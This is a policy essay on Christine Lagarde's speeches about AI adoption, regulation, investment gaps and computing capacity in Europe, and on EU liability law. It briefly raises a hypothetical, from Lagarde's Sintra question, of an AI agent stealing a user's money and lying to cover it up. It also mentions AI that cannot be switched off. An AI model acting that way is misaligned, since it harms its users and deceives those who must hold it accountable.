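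In *The transformative power of AI*, a speech in Frankfurt on 1 April, Lagarde (2025) said that Europe was still suffering from its slowness with the internet. The technology sector accounts for about two-thirds of the productivity gap that has opened between the EU and the United States since 2000. She said that whether AI would narrow the gap depended on "funding, regulation and energy".

Lagarde said investors had put about €33 billion into AI companies in the EU between 2018 and 2023, compared with more than €120 billion in the United States. She added that the EU had about a quarter as many dedicated data centres as the United States, and she expected their electricity use to triple by 2030.

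She cited ECB research which found that regulation and weak institutions harm high-tech sectors more than mature ones, because radical technologies are riskier to invest in. If institutions across the EU worked as well as the best ones, the share of investment going to AI-intensive sectors would rise by more than 10 percentage points. Her example of a well-functioning institution was a court able to defend an asset that nobody can patent, such as a set of AI prompts.

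Lagarde gave a second speech under the same main title in Bratislava on 24 November, five days after the Commission's proposal. Lagarde (2025) asked Europe to "remove all the obstacles" to adopting AI, and named high energy costs, fragmented regulations and capital markets that had failed to integrate. She said Europe had missed its chance to go first but could be a "strong second mover" by using AI widely across its industries instead of trying to outdo the leading models. The speech does not mention the Commission's proposal or the AI Act, although TechCentral.ie set the speech and the proposal side by side, which could suggest that she was endorsing it.

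By August 2026 the single market was at the centre of her argument. Lagarde (2026), in *Panel remarks about the European economy*, told business leaders in Geneva that euro area firms expected to devote about 9% of their investment to AI that year. She cited research showing that when the share of domestic competitors a firm believes are investing in AI rises by 1 percentage point, the firm raises its own expected AI investment rate by about 0.6 points. The effect largely stops at national borders, so a French company feels little pressure from a German rival's investment.

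Europe's capital markets are also divided by national borders. Fast-growing companies in the EU and San Francisco raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year the European ones have raised about 50% less, and about 12% of them have moved outside the EU. Lagarde supported "EU Inc.", a proposed legal form that would let a company incorporate once and operate across the EU under one set of rules. Vasques and Bertuzzi reported in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* that lawmakers hoped to approve it by the end of 2026, along with a capital markets package that still divided governments.

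In Vienna on 14 September, Lagarde spoke about Europe's dependence on foreign AI suppliers. The United States had produced 59 notable AI models the previous year, China 35, and France and the UK one each, according to *Lagarde*, Stan's 2026 report for The Next Web. The United States hosted three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. If a supplier cut off access or changed its terms, every sector would be affected at once. She called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe".

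Lagarde put the shortfall in European data centres at up to €600 billion over ten years. In Frankfurt on 20 November she gave a figure of about €1.3 trillion for a different goal, raising Europe's share of world AI computing from 5% to 15% by 2030, according to Business AM's *La présidente de la BCE, Christine Lagarde : l'indécision européenne menace l'autonomie économique* (2026). She added that governments find it hard to justify such spending while models and computing power are so easy to buy abroad.

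Her estimates of what Europe would gain vary a lot. In April 2025 she gave a range of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, which compounds to between 3% and 16% over ten years. In Bratislava the range was 0.8 to 1.3 points, or roughly 8% to 14% over ten years. In Vienna she said fast adoption could raise productivity by up to 4% over a decade (Ecker, 2026, *Lagarde in Wien*). The estimates do not all measure productivity the same way, but her best case in Vienna was about half her worst case in Bratislava. Even 0.3 points a year would matter to an economy whose comparable productivity growth had averaged 0.5%, but it is a much weaker reason for taking risks with safety than 1.5 points would be.

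### Fewer rules, or the same rules everywhere

A complaint about fragmented rules is different from a complaint about strict ones. Suppose a company sells in ten countries with different AI rules, and meeting each country's rules costs €300,000, for a total of €3 million. A single European law that is twice as demanding and costs €600,000 to meet would save the company €2.4 million. A company that sells only at home would pay twice as much as before, so small firms can sincerely oppose a law that helps larger ones expand.

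Lagarde mostly asks for uniform rules. EU Inc. would be a new European law. In Bratislava she also wanted Europe to use the single market to "enforce interoperability and open standards" so that customers could switch between AI models, which would mean more regulation. The AI Act is one law in place of a possible 27, although national authorities enforce much of it and may interpret it differently.

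Lagarde does want some rules to be lighter. In April 2025 she said it was widely recognised that Europe must "simplify complex digital regulations", and according to the ECB research she cited, regulation is partly to blame, along with poor institutions. But her figures cannot show that the AI Act caused the investment gap. The gap opened between 2018 and 2023, before the Act was law, and when she spoke, only the Act's earliest provisions had applied, for two months. Fear of the coming law may have deterred some investors after 2021, but the gap in venture capital is much older than that.

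Critics of the Act have better evidence from 2024, when Apple and Meta both held back AI products from the EU and blamed its regulations. The companies were complaining mainly about competition and privacy law, but Europeans still went without the products. Europe is trying to catch up by adopting AI developed elsewhere, so losing access to it would be especially harmful.

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of developers, most of them American, while its high-risk duties apply to the banks, employers and hospitals that Lagarde wants to see using AI. Europe could ease the second group's paperwork and keep strict tests for the most powerful models, which is roughly what the May 2026 deal does. Lagarde could consistently support that approach if her main fear is AI that can't be switched off.

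Her other fear in Florence is harder to reconcile with the deal, which postpones the duties meant to protect people whom an algorithm turns down for a loan or a job. Faster adoption with weaker checks would let algorithms make more of the decisions that she told the students people did not want to leave to them. Her position on the most powerful models has also become more difficult since Bratislava, where she said Europe need not outdo the leading models. In Vienna, by Stan's account, she said Europe must produce its own AI. If European companies build models as powerful as the leading ones, the strictest duties will apply to them as well.

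While calling for an international framework on 5 November 2026, Lagarde acknowledged a trade-off between regulation on one side and innovation, competitiveness and the risks of developing a new technology on the other, according to a paraphrase by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The agency does not report how much growth she would give up for safety.

Liability rules may serve both aims. At the ECB's forum in Sintra, Portugal, in June 2026, Lagarde asked OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, whether the designer, the developer or the owner would be responsible if an AI agent stole her money and lied to cover it up. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lagarde solleva nodo responsabilita' legale per gli agenti AI* (2026) quotes his reply that no single company could decide this and that it would take a legal framework. He compared it to credit cards, where card companies now normally refund customers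 whose details have been stolen, though they did not always do so.

That protection makes people more willing to pay by card, and a bank would likewise find it easier to let an AI agent handle payments if it knew who would cover the losses. The EU has only part of such a framework. The Commission abandoned a draft law on AI liability in 2025. A revised law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like the one Lagarde described.
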